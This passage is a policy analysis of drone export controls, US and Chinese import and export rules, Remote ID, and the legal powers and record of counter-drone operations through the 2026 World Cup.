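DJI rates its Mavic 3, a popular camera drone that weighs about 900 grams, for 46 minutes in the air, a distance of 30 kilometers and winds of 12 meters per second (43 km/h). The distance is a tenth of the missile regime's 300-kilometer threshold, and the Category I payload is more than 500 times the drone's own weight. The Mavic 3 is much closer to the Wassenaar thresholds. It meets the half-hour test, but its wind rating is just below the limit. An FPV racing drone usually lands within ten minutes, too soon to meet the half-hour test.

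Some civilian drones meet the Wassenaar test, such as a fixed-wing surveying drone that flies for more than an hour out of its operator's sight. A skilled hobbyist could also build a drone that meets it. An American exporter would need a license, or an exception to the requirement, to send such a drone to almost any country except Canada.

Large farm drones can meet the missile regime's test for sprayers, which exists because a sprayer could spread a chemical or biological agent. A comment by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that DJI's Agras T100 weighs 386 pounds at takeoff and can dispense 40 liters a minute (FDD 2026).

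A part can also need a license when the drone does not. The Commerce Department controls many thermal cameras more strictly if they record more than nine frames per second, so some manufacturers sell versions slowed to stay within that limit.

Drones and parts below all these thresholds can go to most countries without a license. Exporters must still obey embargoes, avoid buyers on government blacklists and refuse sales they know are for a prohibited purpose, such as delivering chemical weapons.

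### When a drone becomes a military item

Arming a drone can move it onto the Munitions List, depending on the weapon. The list includes drones specially designed to incorporate a "defense article", which means another item on the list. Bombs and grenades are defense articles. Most ordinary handguns have not been since 2020, when the government moved them to the Commerce Department's control.

A drone designed to drop grenades would therefore need a State Department license for export, while one that carries an ordinary pistol might not meet this definition. Commerce would still require a license for the pistol in almost every case. Federal firearms law similarly separates bombs from handguns.

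The Munitions List separately covers firearms specially designed to integrate fire control, automatic tracking or automatic firing. Under a note to that entry, merely attaching something to a gun or its rail doesn't count as integration. Whether a pistol on a drone becomes a military item could therefore depend on how closely the designer has integrated the aiming system with the gun. The list also covers flight control systems specially designed for swarms of drones that coordinate with one another without human intervention.

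### The changes of 2025

The most publicized recent changes make it easier to export large military drones. In 2020 the first Trump administration began treating some Category I drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as Category II, so that the presumption of denial would no longer apply to them. The Biden administration kept that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review export requests for such drones much as it does those for crewed aircraft.

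The U.S. reinterpretation of Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) rules could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia, according to a Reuters report cited in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* describes the change as modest and calls for a more radical one, arguing that allies with American missiles and drones are "part of the solution". The debate hardly affects hobbyists, because small drones were already far below the thresholds.

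The State Department (2025) also revised the Munitions List that September, removing items that no longer warranted control and adding others. It created a license exemption for certain activities with unmanned underwater vehicles, but no general exemption for hobby drones or general ban on them.

### Software that anyone can download

The Commerce Department's export rules do not apply to most published software. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines software as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. The Wassenaar list similarly excludes software in the public domain, so the principle applies well beyond the United States.

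The free autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 easily fit this definition. So does most free vision code, including programs that recognize people or follow a moving car. The exemption does not depend on how useful the code would be in a weapon, and Russia or an armed group can download the same version as anyone else.

Some published encryption software and certain files for making guns remain under the Commerce Department's control. Neither exception covers autopilots or object tracking.

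Publishing military software doesn't necessarily free it from export controls. Under the compliance steps in the eCFR, exporters check whether another agency has exclusive control over the software before they consider whether it is publicly available. If a programmer writes code specifically for a Munitions List item, such as a swarm controller that synchronizes attacks, the State Department's rules apply instead. Those rules have their own definition of public domain, and the department has argued that posting controlled technical data online without permission does not place it in the public domain.

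The boundary is hardest to apply to code that tracks an object. A general program that keeps a person in the center of the frame can be used to film skiers. A version written to work with a specific military munition is probably under State Department control, even if most of the code is the same.

### The fight over printable gun files

The nearest precedent concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that in May 2013 posted files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic 3D-printed pistol. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times within days. The State Department then told the company to take them down while the department considered whether the files were controlled technical data. It reasoned that posting them online was an export because foreigners could download them.

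The company removed the files, although copies remained elsewhere online, and sued in 2015. A federal judge in Texas refused to let it post the files while the case continued, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal in 2016. The judges mostly compared the harm each side would suffer in the meantime and did not decide whether the restriction violated free speech.

In 2018 the Trump administration settled, agreeing to allow publication and pay almost $40,000 toward the company's legal costs. Washington and other states sued to stop the release. Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the release, and in 2019 ruled that the State Department had acted unlawfully by changing its position without adequately explaining why.

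The administration then tried to transfer control of most civilian firearms, and the related files, to Commerce. Lasnik blocked the transfer of the files. The Ninth Circuit reversed him in April 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the removal of items from the Munitions List. The court's order took effect that May, and the State Department directed people who wanted licenses for the files to Commerce, according to the Federal Register.

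Commerce had written its exception for gun files before taking over. The exception applies when someone posts online software or technology for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver, in a format ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. Such files need an export license even after they are public. The exception restricts only export, which includes posting the files online. Unlike the blueprint offense in New South Wales, it does not stop an American from keeping a copy.

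The gun-file case shows that the government can exclude one kind of file from the publication exemption. It could do the same for drone code, but that exclusion would be harder to define. A file for a pistol frame produces a controlled item each time someone uses it, while an autopilot usually runs on a machine that needs no export license. Commerce would have to define the excluded code by a feature that filming and rescue programs lack, such as steering an aircraft into a person. Existing copies would also remain in circulation, as they did with the Liberator.

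### A code upload and a parcel

Suppose a hobbyist in Ohio writes a program that lets a small drone follow a car its pilot chooses. The hobbyist posts the source code on a public site under an open license, and people in 40 countries download it. Because the code is published, the Commerce Department's export rules don't apply, and the hobbyist doesn't have to ask who the users are.

Published code remains outside Commerce's rules even if a foreign militia tells the hobbyist it wants to adapt the code to a bomb-carrying drone. But helping the militia do so could be a "defense service", which requires a State Department license. In the department's view, assistance with a military item can be a defense service even if it relies entirely on public information. The hobbyist could also face charges for supporting terrorists or aiding a particular crime.

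Suppose the hobbyist loads the same program onto a small computer, packs it with a drone and a camera, and mails the kit to a buyer in France. The published program is still exempt, but the hardware isn't, because Commerce's rules cover nearly all goods in the United States. If the drone falls below the thresholds and the camera isn't a controlled type, the hobbyist probably needs no license. They should still check the buyer's name against the government's lists, and may have to file an export declaration if the goods are worth more than $2,500.

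Sending the kit without a license would be illegal if the buyer were in Iran, or if the French address belonged to a company that forwards parcels to Russia. A willful violation of Commerce Department rules is punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the hobbyist designed the drone to carry grenades, exporting it would require a State Department license, even to France.

Export law gives the government much more control over shipped drones and parts than over code published online, although the code could help far more people. A customs officer can stop a parcel at the border, and the sender knows at least one name and address. Even so, resellers can easily get civilian hardware past such controls, as the chips in Russian weapons show.

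### The US list of foreign drones

Import law affects what Americans can buy. The most important measure comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before a company can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, and new models on the list cannot get authorization.

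Until late 2025 the list mainly named particular companies, such as Huawei. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) added every foreign-made drone and "critical component" on December 22, after an interagency review found that they posed such a risk. The components include flight controllers, radios, cameras, batteries and motors. The measure, often called a DJI ban, applies equally to drones made in France or Taiwan.

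The FCC (2026) explained that people who already own a drone may keep using it, and that shops may continue to import and sell models the agency had already authorized. People generally may not buy an unauthorized new model abroad and fly it in the United States. The rules cover a component only if its maker designed it primarily for drones, so they don't cover an ordinary camera that someone could attach to one. Generic batteries usually didn't need authorization before and still don't.

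In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on a Pentagon list of trusted models and those that meet the "Buy American" standard. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), that standard requires manufacture in the United States and, unless the product is available off the shelf, more than 65 percent domestic components by cost. The exemptions were due to expire at the end of 2026, but the FCC extended them in July, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Extends Trusted-Drone Exemptions, Opens Path to Broader Import Bans* reported. Companies can also apply for approval of individual products.

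A US agency removed Chinese toy drones from the import ban list in June, after the Pentagon decided that "unsophisticated, low-risk toys" lacked the range, sensors and payload of other drones (Shepardson, 2026, *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*).

In July 2026 the FCC extended the listing, which originally did not cover ground robots, to foreign-made mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, connect to a network and can navigate at least partly by themselves. This is one of the few measures that treat drones and ground robots roughly alike. Unitree, for example, could not sell a new robot dog of that kind in the United States without an exemption, but existing models could stay on the market.

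DJI challenged its listing in the Ninth Circuit in February. Its *Petition for Review* (2026) argues that the FCC exceeded its authority, ignored required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment. The court does not appear to have ruled. *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the FCC revoked some DJI and Autel authorizations in January without publicly naming the devices.

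### Proposals to remove models already on sale

On July 17, 2026, the FCC proposed stopping further imports and sales of certain foreign drone and component models it had already authorized (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology*, 2026). Several companies suspected of selling DJI products under their own brands could also lose access to the market, according to *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* (Moon, 2026).

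Four days later, the FCC (2026) proposed the same treatment for foreign "military-grade" drones. It would include any drone that:

- weighs 55 pounds or more at takeoff
- can spray pesticides or similar substances
- has a thermal camera or a laser sensor that maps its surroundings
- is specially designed to incorporate a defense article
- is built to fly in a coordinated group, even for a light show

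Docking stations, where drones land and recharge unattended, would also count. The FCC adapted the last two items from the Munitions List but added light shows, which that list doesn't cover. Search teams use thermal cameras to find missing people at night, so "military-grade" would cover a lot of ordinary rescue equipment.

FDD supported treating drones with thermal cameras and laser sensors as military-grade, and pointed out that Russia has used drones to deliver chemical agents against Ukrainian positions. That is a reasonable argument for watching large sprayers closely, but it doesn't explain why the proposal exempts American-made drones with the same features.

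Owners could keep flying affected drones under this proposal too. The permanent rules on previously authorized equipment were still pending on October 27, according to another Wiley alert, *Covered List Roundup*.

### China's controls on drone parts

China makes most of the world's small drones and many of the motors, batteries and flight controllers that other manufacturers use. In September 2023 it began requiring export licenses for certain drones, engines, thermal cameras, radars and radio equipment. A year later it revised the rules and dropped a temporary control on some consumer drones. China also bars exporters from supplying unlisted civilian drones if they know, or should know, that the buyer will use them for terrorism, military purposes or weapons of mass destruction.

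The last rule is broadly worded, but its reach depends on what the exporter knows. A Chinese company that sells motors to a hobby shop in Ohio learns nothing about the shop's customers. China's list of controlled parts, like the American thresholds, mainly covers equipment more capable than a hobbyist needs.

Beijing has had more effect when it targeted particular companies or materials. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker, after the company sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its main battery supplier and rationed customers to one battery per drone while it looked for other suppliers. In April 2025 China began requiring licenses to export several rare earths and related magnets, including some used in motors. These measures can delay production, but they affect a company that needs thousands of parts much more than a person who needs four motors.

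### Less supply or another source

The December 2025 listing will probably reduce the choice of new drones in American shops, at least for a while. If American drones remain more expensive, fewer people may buy one on impulse. But people can still use existing drones, shops may sell older models, and a domestic drone can carry as much as a similar Chinese one.

The government's stated reasons suggest that it never aimed to reduce the total supply. Its determination states that drones and their critical components "must be produced in the United States" and calls for a stronger domestic industry. It also states that this would reduce the risk of direct attacks, which is plausible for some attacks. Switching manufacturers addresses the risk that a foreign government might disable an American fleet through a software update or use the drones' data to plan an operation. It would not have stopped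 the Pennsylvania man who dropped explosives from a drone, because his crime did not depend on where the drone came from.

Companies also have an incentive to disguise a product's origin. In July the FCC moved to revoke two authorizations it had recently granted to Odyssey Robot, which it accused of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States. If the accusation is true, the listing led the company to relabel its drone without changing where it came from.

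Paterson and Khalil, who propose controls on safety features instead of origin, point out that the US measure does not affect DJI drones in other countries. It may also cause problems for American police and rescue services that depend on DJI drones.

Chinese controls also push manufacturers to find other suppliers. If India, Taiwan and the United States build new factories for motors and flight controllers, the world could have more sources of weaponizable parts than before. Both governments' measures can still matter in a war or a trade dispute, where access to thousands of parts a month is important. A lone attacker needs only one drone, so for that person the measures mostly change which brand is available and at what price.

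### UN guidance on terrorists and drones

The UN Security Council has addressed supply to terrorists more directly, but its binding rules are either very general or too narrow to cover most hobby drones. Resolution 1373, adopted after the September 11 attacks in 2001, requires states to stop the supply of weapons to terrorists but does not mention drones. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires states to control the means of delivering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including through export controls. It covers "unmanned systems" only if they are specially designed to deliver such weapons.

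In Resolution 2370 (2017), the UN Security Council condemned the flow of drones and their components to Islamic State, al-Qaeda and associated groups. In the 2022 Delhi Declaration, members of the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee agreed to develop guidance on terrorists' use of new technology. The resulting Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on drones, adopted in December 2023, are not binding. They encourage governments to assess the risk, review their laws, work with manufacturers and sellers, and respect human rights.

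This approach works better against organized groups than against individuals. A manufacturer can investigate a distributor that suddenly orders 500 drones for a town near a war zone, and customs services can share the names of front companies. A person who buys one camera drone at a local shop gives the seller no comparable warning, and checking the buyer's name against a list of known terrorists would help only if it was already there.

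## Whether authorities can identify and stop an armed drone

An attacker who buys or builds a drone unnoticed still has to fly it, which gives the authorities a chance to detect the drone, find its pilot or bring it down. In the United States they rely mainly on Remote ID and on counter-drone powers, which Congress extended to state and local police in December 2025, but both work best against people who aren't trying to hide.

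### What Remote ID broadcasts

A drone with Remote ID uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast an identifying number, its position, altitude and speed, and its pilot's location. The FAA calls this a "digital license plate", according to *Drones* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. People nearby can pick up the signal with a phone app, but only officials with access to the FAA's registry can match the number to an owner.

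Most registered drones must broadcast Remote ID signals, as FLYING's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* explains. The rule exempts recreational drones under 0.55 pounds and drones flown at certain FAA-approved sites, usually model aircraft fields. Drones manufactured since September 2022 typically have the equipment built in. Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, which gives the takeoff point instead of the pilot's current location.

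Many owners don't comply with the broadcast requirement. Researchers working with the FAA placed sensors around the country and recorded more than 6,000 flights. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA’s Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reported that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting during the study, though some of the others may simply not have flown. The sensors picked up signals reliably only within a mile, a distance a drone flying at 40 miles an hour covers in 90 seconds. According to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), officials at the 2026 World Cup expected to have about that long to decide what to do after detecting a drone.

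Rupprecht Law's *Remote ID Compliance Research* found that 4,612 registered aircraft from DJI and three other brands, 62 percent of the total, appeared not to comply with Remote ID rules. That implies a total of only about 7,500, so the count probably covers mostly large farm drones and is a poor guide to ordinary camera drones. The more useful finding is that operators whose drones lack built-in Remote ID hardly ever seem to have added a Remote ID module.

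Police have also been slow to use Remote ID. In 2024, the state and local agencies that GAO contacted knew little about it. The FAA has since built a tool for looking up a drone's registration, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can use it. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access.

### Home-built drones

The FAA requires manufacturers to build Remote ID into new drones but exempts people who build their own. A home builder must still attach a module or fly only at an approved site, but no factory or shop checks that they do, so someone planning an attack can leave the module off. Police who find the drone in a garage can't act on the missing module, because the requirement applies only to flight.

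Compliance with Remote ID is also too low for authorities to adopt Paterson and Khalil's idea of treating every unidentified drone as a potential threat. Remote ID can still help against an attacker who uses an ordinary shop-bought drone and doesn't realize it is broadcasting their location.

### From hard limits to warnings

Geofencing is meant to prevent a flight, not to identify the pilot. The drone compares its satellite position with a stored map. Under a hard limit, it won't take off inside a restricted area and stops at the boundary of one.

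DJI introduced such limits voluntarily more than a decade ago. In January 2025 it replaced them in the United States with on-screen warnings that a pilot can dismiss, ten months before it announced the worldwide change. The company argued that pilots should be responsible for their own flights and that Remote ID now gave authorities a way to enforce the rules. The argument about Remote ID is weak while so many drones don't broadcast it. But the hard limits also hindered rescue teams and other authorized pilots, who sometimes had to ask DJI to unlock their drones.

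It is unclear how many careless flights DJI's hard limits prevented. The National Football League logged about a dozen drone incursions at its stadiums in the 2017 season and 2,845 incidents in 2023, according to CSIS. The increase came before DJI dropped those limits in the United States, though better detection probably explains part of it.

A hard limit can only help if the map is current. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes a 26-year-old Texan who allegedly flew a DJI Mavic 3 in restricted airspace in Houston on June 11, 2026, while trying to film a church. The old system might have stopped him if DJI's map had included the temporary restriction.

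Geofencing does much less about a deliberate attacker. A home-built drone may have none, and in free autopilot software the user draws the boundary.

### Why stopping a drone could be a federal crime

Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can count as aircraft sabotage. Hacking into its controls can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and jamming its signals can violate communications law. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that even intercepting the signal between drone and pilot can count as wiretapping. Congress wrote most of these laws to protect airline passengers, phone calls and computers, and the laws did not clearly permit police to act against a dangerous drone.

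In 2018, in the same act that contains Section 363, Congress exempted the Justice Department and DHS from several of these laws so that they could track, take over or destroy drones that threatened certain facilities and events. Officers used such powers at the 2024 Boston Marathon, where they seized a drone in midair near the finish line, landed it and checked whether it was dangerous.

The 2018 law had large gaps. It did not provide for permanent protection of civilian airports or power plants, and state prisons could not use the same equipment as federal ones. Hardee and Torphy told the Senate in July 2025 that Congress had extended the law 12 times without changing it.

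### What state and local police may do now

The SAFER SKIES Act gave similar powers to trained state and local police and prison staff, and lengthened sentences for crimes committed with drones. An interim rule on how to use those powers took effect on July 1, 2026, during the World Cup and before the public could comment.

The Department of Homeland Security's rule, published as *6 CFR Part 124*, creates two certificates. The first, which officers earn online, lets them detect drones, warn pilots and confiscate drones that are no longer flying. Officers need the second to take over, disable or destroy a drone in flight, and it normally requires a two-week course at an FBI center in Alabama. Prison staff can take a shorter course. Contractors may maintain the equipment but may not use it to stop a drone.

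A certified officer may stop a drone only if it poses a "credible threat", meaning that a reasonable person with the same training would conclude that it poses a risk the officer can describe. Unusual attachments or modifications can support that conclusion, so a visible weapon would usually be enough. The officer must use the least disruptive method that works and must not create a greater danger than the drone does. A commander can order the officer not to act, but cannot order the officer to bring down a drone the officer believes is not a credible threat.

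The rule also sets a timetable:

| When | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| 30 days before a planned operation to stop drones | Notify federal agencies |
| 7 days before | Submit a signed plan that a lawyer has reviewed |
| Within 5 minutes of switching on equipment to stop a drone | Tell the FAA |
| Within 48 hours of stopping a drone | Report what happened |
| Within 180 days | Delete intercepted control signals, unless an exception applies |

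An agency or officer who knowingly skips the required federal coordination can be fined up to $100,000 per violation. The state and local powers expire at the end of 2031, according to an FCC order (2026).

If a drone puts lives at immediate risk, officers can act first and notify federal agencies within two hours. This exception covers only agencies that already have fully certified staff and authorized equipment. An officer at a small-town parade who has only the online certificate may track an armed drone but may not bring it down, even to save lives. Prosecutors would be very unlikely to charge an officer who did so for that reason.

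Most U.S. police agencies have no officer trained at the FBI's counter-drone center. The Congressional Research Service reports that the center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by July 1, 2026, and the United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies. A trained team can help a neighboring department under a written agreement, but only if it is close enough to arrive in time.

Police are also limited in what equipment they can use. The government keeps one list of approved types of technology and another of approved products. If it hasn't yet approved any product of a given type, the interim rule lets police use an unlisted one. But the FCC's temporary permission to transmit covers only listed products, so a department could own a jammer that the rule allows and still need separate FCC permission to use it.

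### Objections from phone companies and civil libertarians

In August 2026 CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, asked the FCC to reconsider its part of the new system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids willful interference with licensed radio communications. FCC staff concluded that local police share the federal government's immunity from this ban when they follow the new rule. CTIA replied that the immunity covers only agents of the federal government, and that local police act independently.

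CTIA seems to have the better argument on the text. The interim rule lists the federal laws it sets aside for local police, including those on aircraft sabotage, computer fraud and wiretapping, but Section 333 isn't among them. The rule also describes a local agency as acting "under its own certified authority". If CTIA is right, police could still use a net or take photographs, but jamming would need a new act of Congress.

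The group's practical worry is that jammers will disrupt lawful communications, which near a stadium could include 911 calls. It wants at least a monitored pilot program first, and it wants police to notify or consult phone companies before using a jammer. It is unclear whether the FCC has decided. The temporary permission lasts 180 days from July 2, so it expires at the end of December 2026 unless the FCC extends it.

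No civil-liberties group appears to have published a detailed objection to the interim rule, but earlier criticisms of counter-drone powers apply to it. The rule requires lawyers to review each plan but doesn't require the warrants that Georgetown law professor Laura Donohue proposed.

The rule bars officers from using the powers solely to disrupt people exercising First Amendment rights, and from counting protected activity as evidence of a threat. But flying in restricted airspace can count as evidence, so a journalist who ignored a questionable FAA restriction could lose the drone. The rule leaves the forfeiture of seized drones to the law of the agency's jurisdiction, so whether owners get the fair hearing the ACLU wants will depend on the state.

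### The FBI's record up to mid-2025

Hardee and Torphy's testimony contains the best public figures on how federal protection against drones worked under the 2018 law. The FBI had run 73 protection operations, at events such as the Super Bowl and New Year's Eve in Times Square. Its teams detected 1,210 drones flying illegally, located the operator in 377 cases (31 percent) and used technology to try to stop 173 of the drones (14 percent). Hardee and Torphy did not say how many of those attempts worked.

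FBI teams with special equipment found fewer than a third of the pilots, which complicates police officials' claim to Jay Stanley of the ACLU that they can resolve virtually every illegal flight by finding the pilot. Some drones probably left before anyone could reach the pilot, and agents may not have pursued flights that looked harmless. Still, most of these pilots were probably careless hobbyists with little reason to hide, so the FBI would presumably find a smaller share of people who had planned to avoid it.

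The teams may be getting faster. At a more recent Super Bowl, the FBI used its own drones to see suspected operators within about 60 seconds, according to Autonomy Global's *FIFA’s World Cup Will Be America’s Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test*. That helped agents tell a hobbyist filming the sunset from someone studying the stadium's defenses.

The bigger problem was that almost no eligible events received protection. More than 240,000 special events could have qualified in that period. Hardee and Torphy say the FBI covered 0.05 percent of them, although 73 out of 240,000 is 0.03 percent. CSIS counted requests instead and found that stadiums and other venues had asked the FBI and DHS for counter-drone help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times.

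### The 2026 World Cup

The World Cup was a much larger test, with 78 matches in 11 American cities over 39 days. The government closed the airspace within about three and a half miles of each stadium and gave $250 million to host states and the Washington area for counter-drone work.

The FBI detected almost 1,600 drones in restricted airspace and seized more than 700, or about 44 percent, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory* (2026). That is a higher share than the 31 percent of operators the FBI had located at earlier events. Seizing a drone isn't quite the same as locating its operator, but more staff and equipment probably helped.

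It is less clear how many drones the authorities stopped in flight. In the Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026), FBI Director Kash Patel said "we took down over 700 drones". The rest of the announcement describes these drones as seized, which may include drones that officers took from pilots on the ground. DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* (2026) reported that officials said in early July they had "mitigated", without using force, more than 300 of the 1,139 drones detected by then. The July figure is probably closer to the number stopped in the air, but "mitigated" is vague.

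The White House's *Federal Success Stories & Metrics* (2026) reports that the tournament ended without a major incident. This is good evidence that a well-funded operation can handle large numbers of careless pilots, who can also be dangerous, as when a drone hit a firefighting airplane in California in January 2025. But the tournament is weak evidence about attackers, since nobody is known to have sent an armed drone toward a match. CSIS wrote during the tournament that very few of the seized drones' operators were malicious, and that the command system had been "tested only against hobbyists".

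### Drones that fly without a radio link

Many counter-drone tools depend on the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Sensors detect the signal and can often trace it to the pilot. In the 2024 case at Vandenberg Space Force Base, detection systems picked up the camera drone, and guards went to where its pilot was standing. Other tools take over the link and land the drone, or jam the link so that the pilot loses control.

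A drone that follows a stored route may not need a radio link to its operator during the flight, and without one, police have no control signal to trace, take over or jam. Jamming satellite navigation could throw some of these drones off course, but it could also disrupt airplanes and phones over a large area. It may not work on drones that navigate by camera.

Radar, cameras and microphones can still detect such a drone, and police may use them without the new federal certificates. Stopping it is harder. Gunfire or an explosion over a crowd could hurt the people below, so officials prefer to catch the drone intact. The only publicly known system at the World Cup that could do this was an interceptor that fires a tethered net and tows the drone away. The other publicly described method for stopping drones was to take over their control links.

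Ordinary route-following software is enough to create this weakness, even without AI. Better recognition software would make it worse, because a drone without a link could then follow a moving target instead of flying to a fixed point. So far, most known American plotters seem to have intended to use ordinary remote-controlled drones, which existing tools have a reasonable chance of stopping if a trained team is there.

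Opponents of restrictions on buying drones can point to counter-drone defenses as an alternative. That argument is fairly strong for the Super Bowl but weak for the thousands of parades and concerts that have no trained counter-drone team, and it will weaken further as more drones can fly without a radio link. Access rules may not do better, however, because an attacker could build a drone without Remote ID and use autopilot software that is already public.

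Explosives law, undercover agents and tips from the public helped police stop several of the known plots, and none of these methods depends on detecting a drone in the air. No public account describes American police bringing down an armed drone before it could attack.
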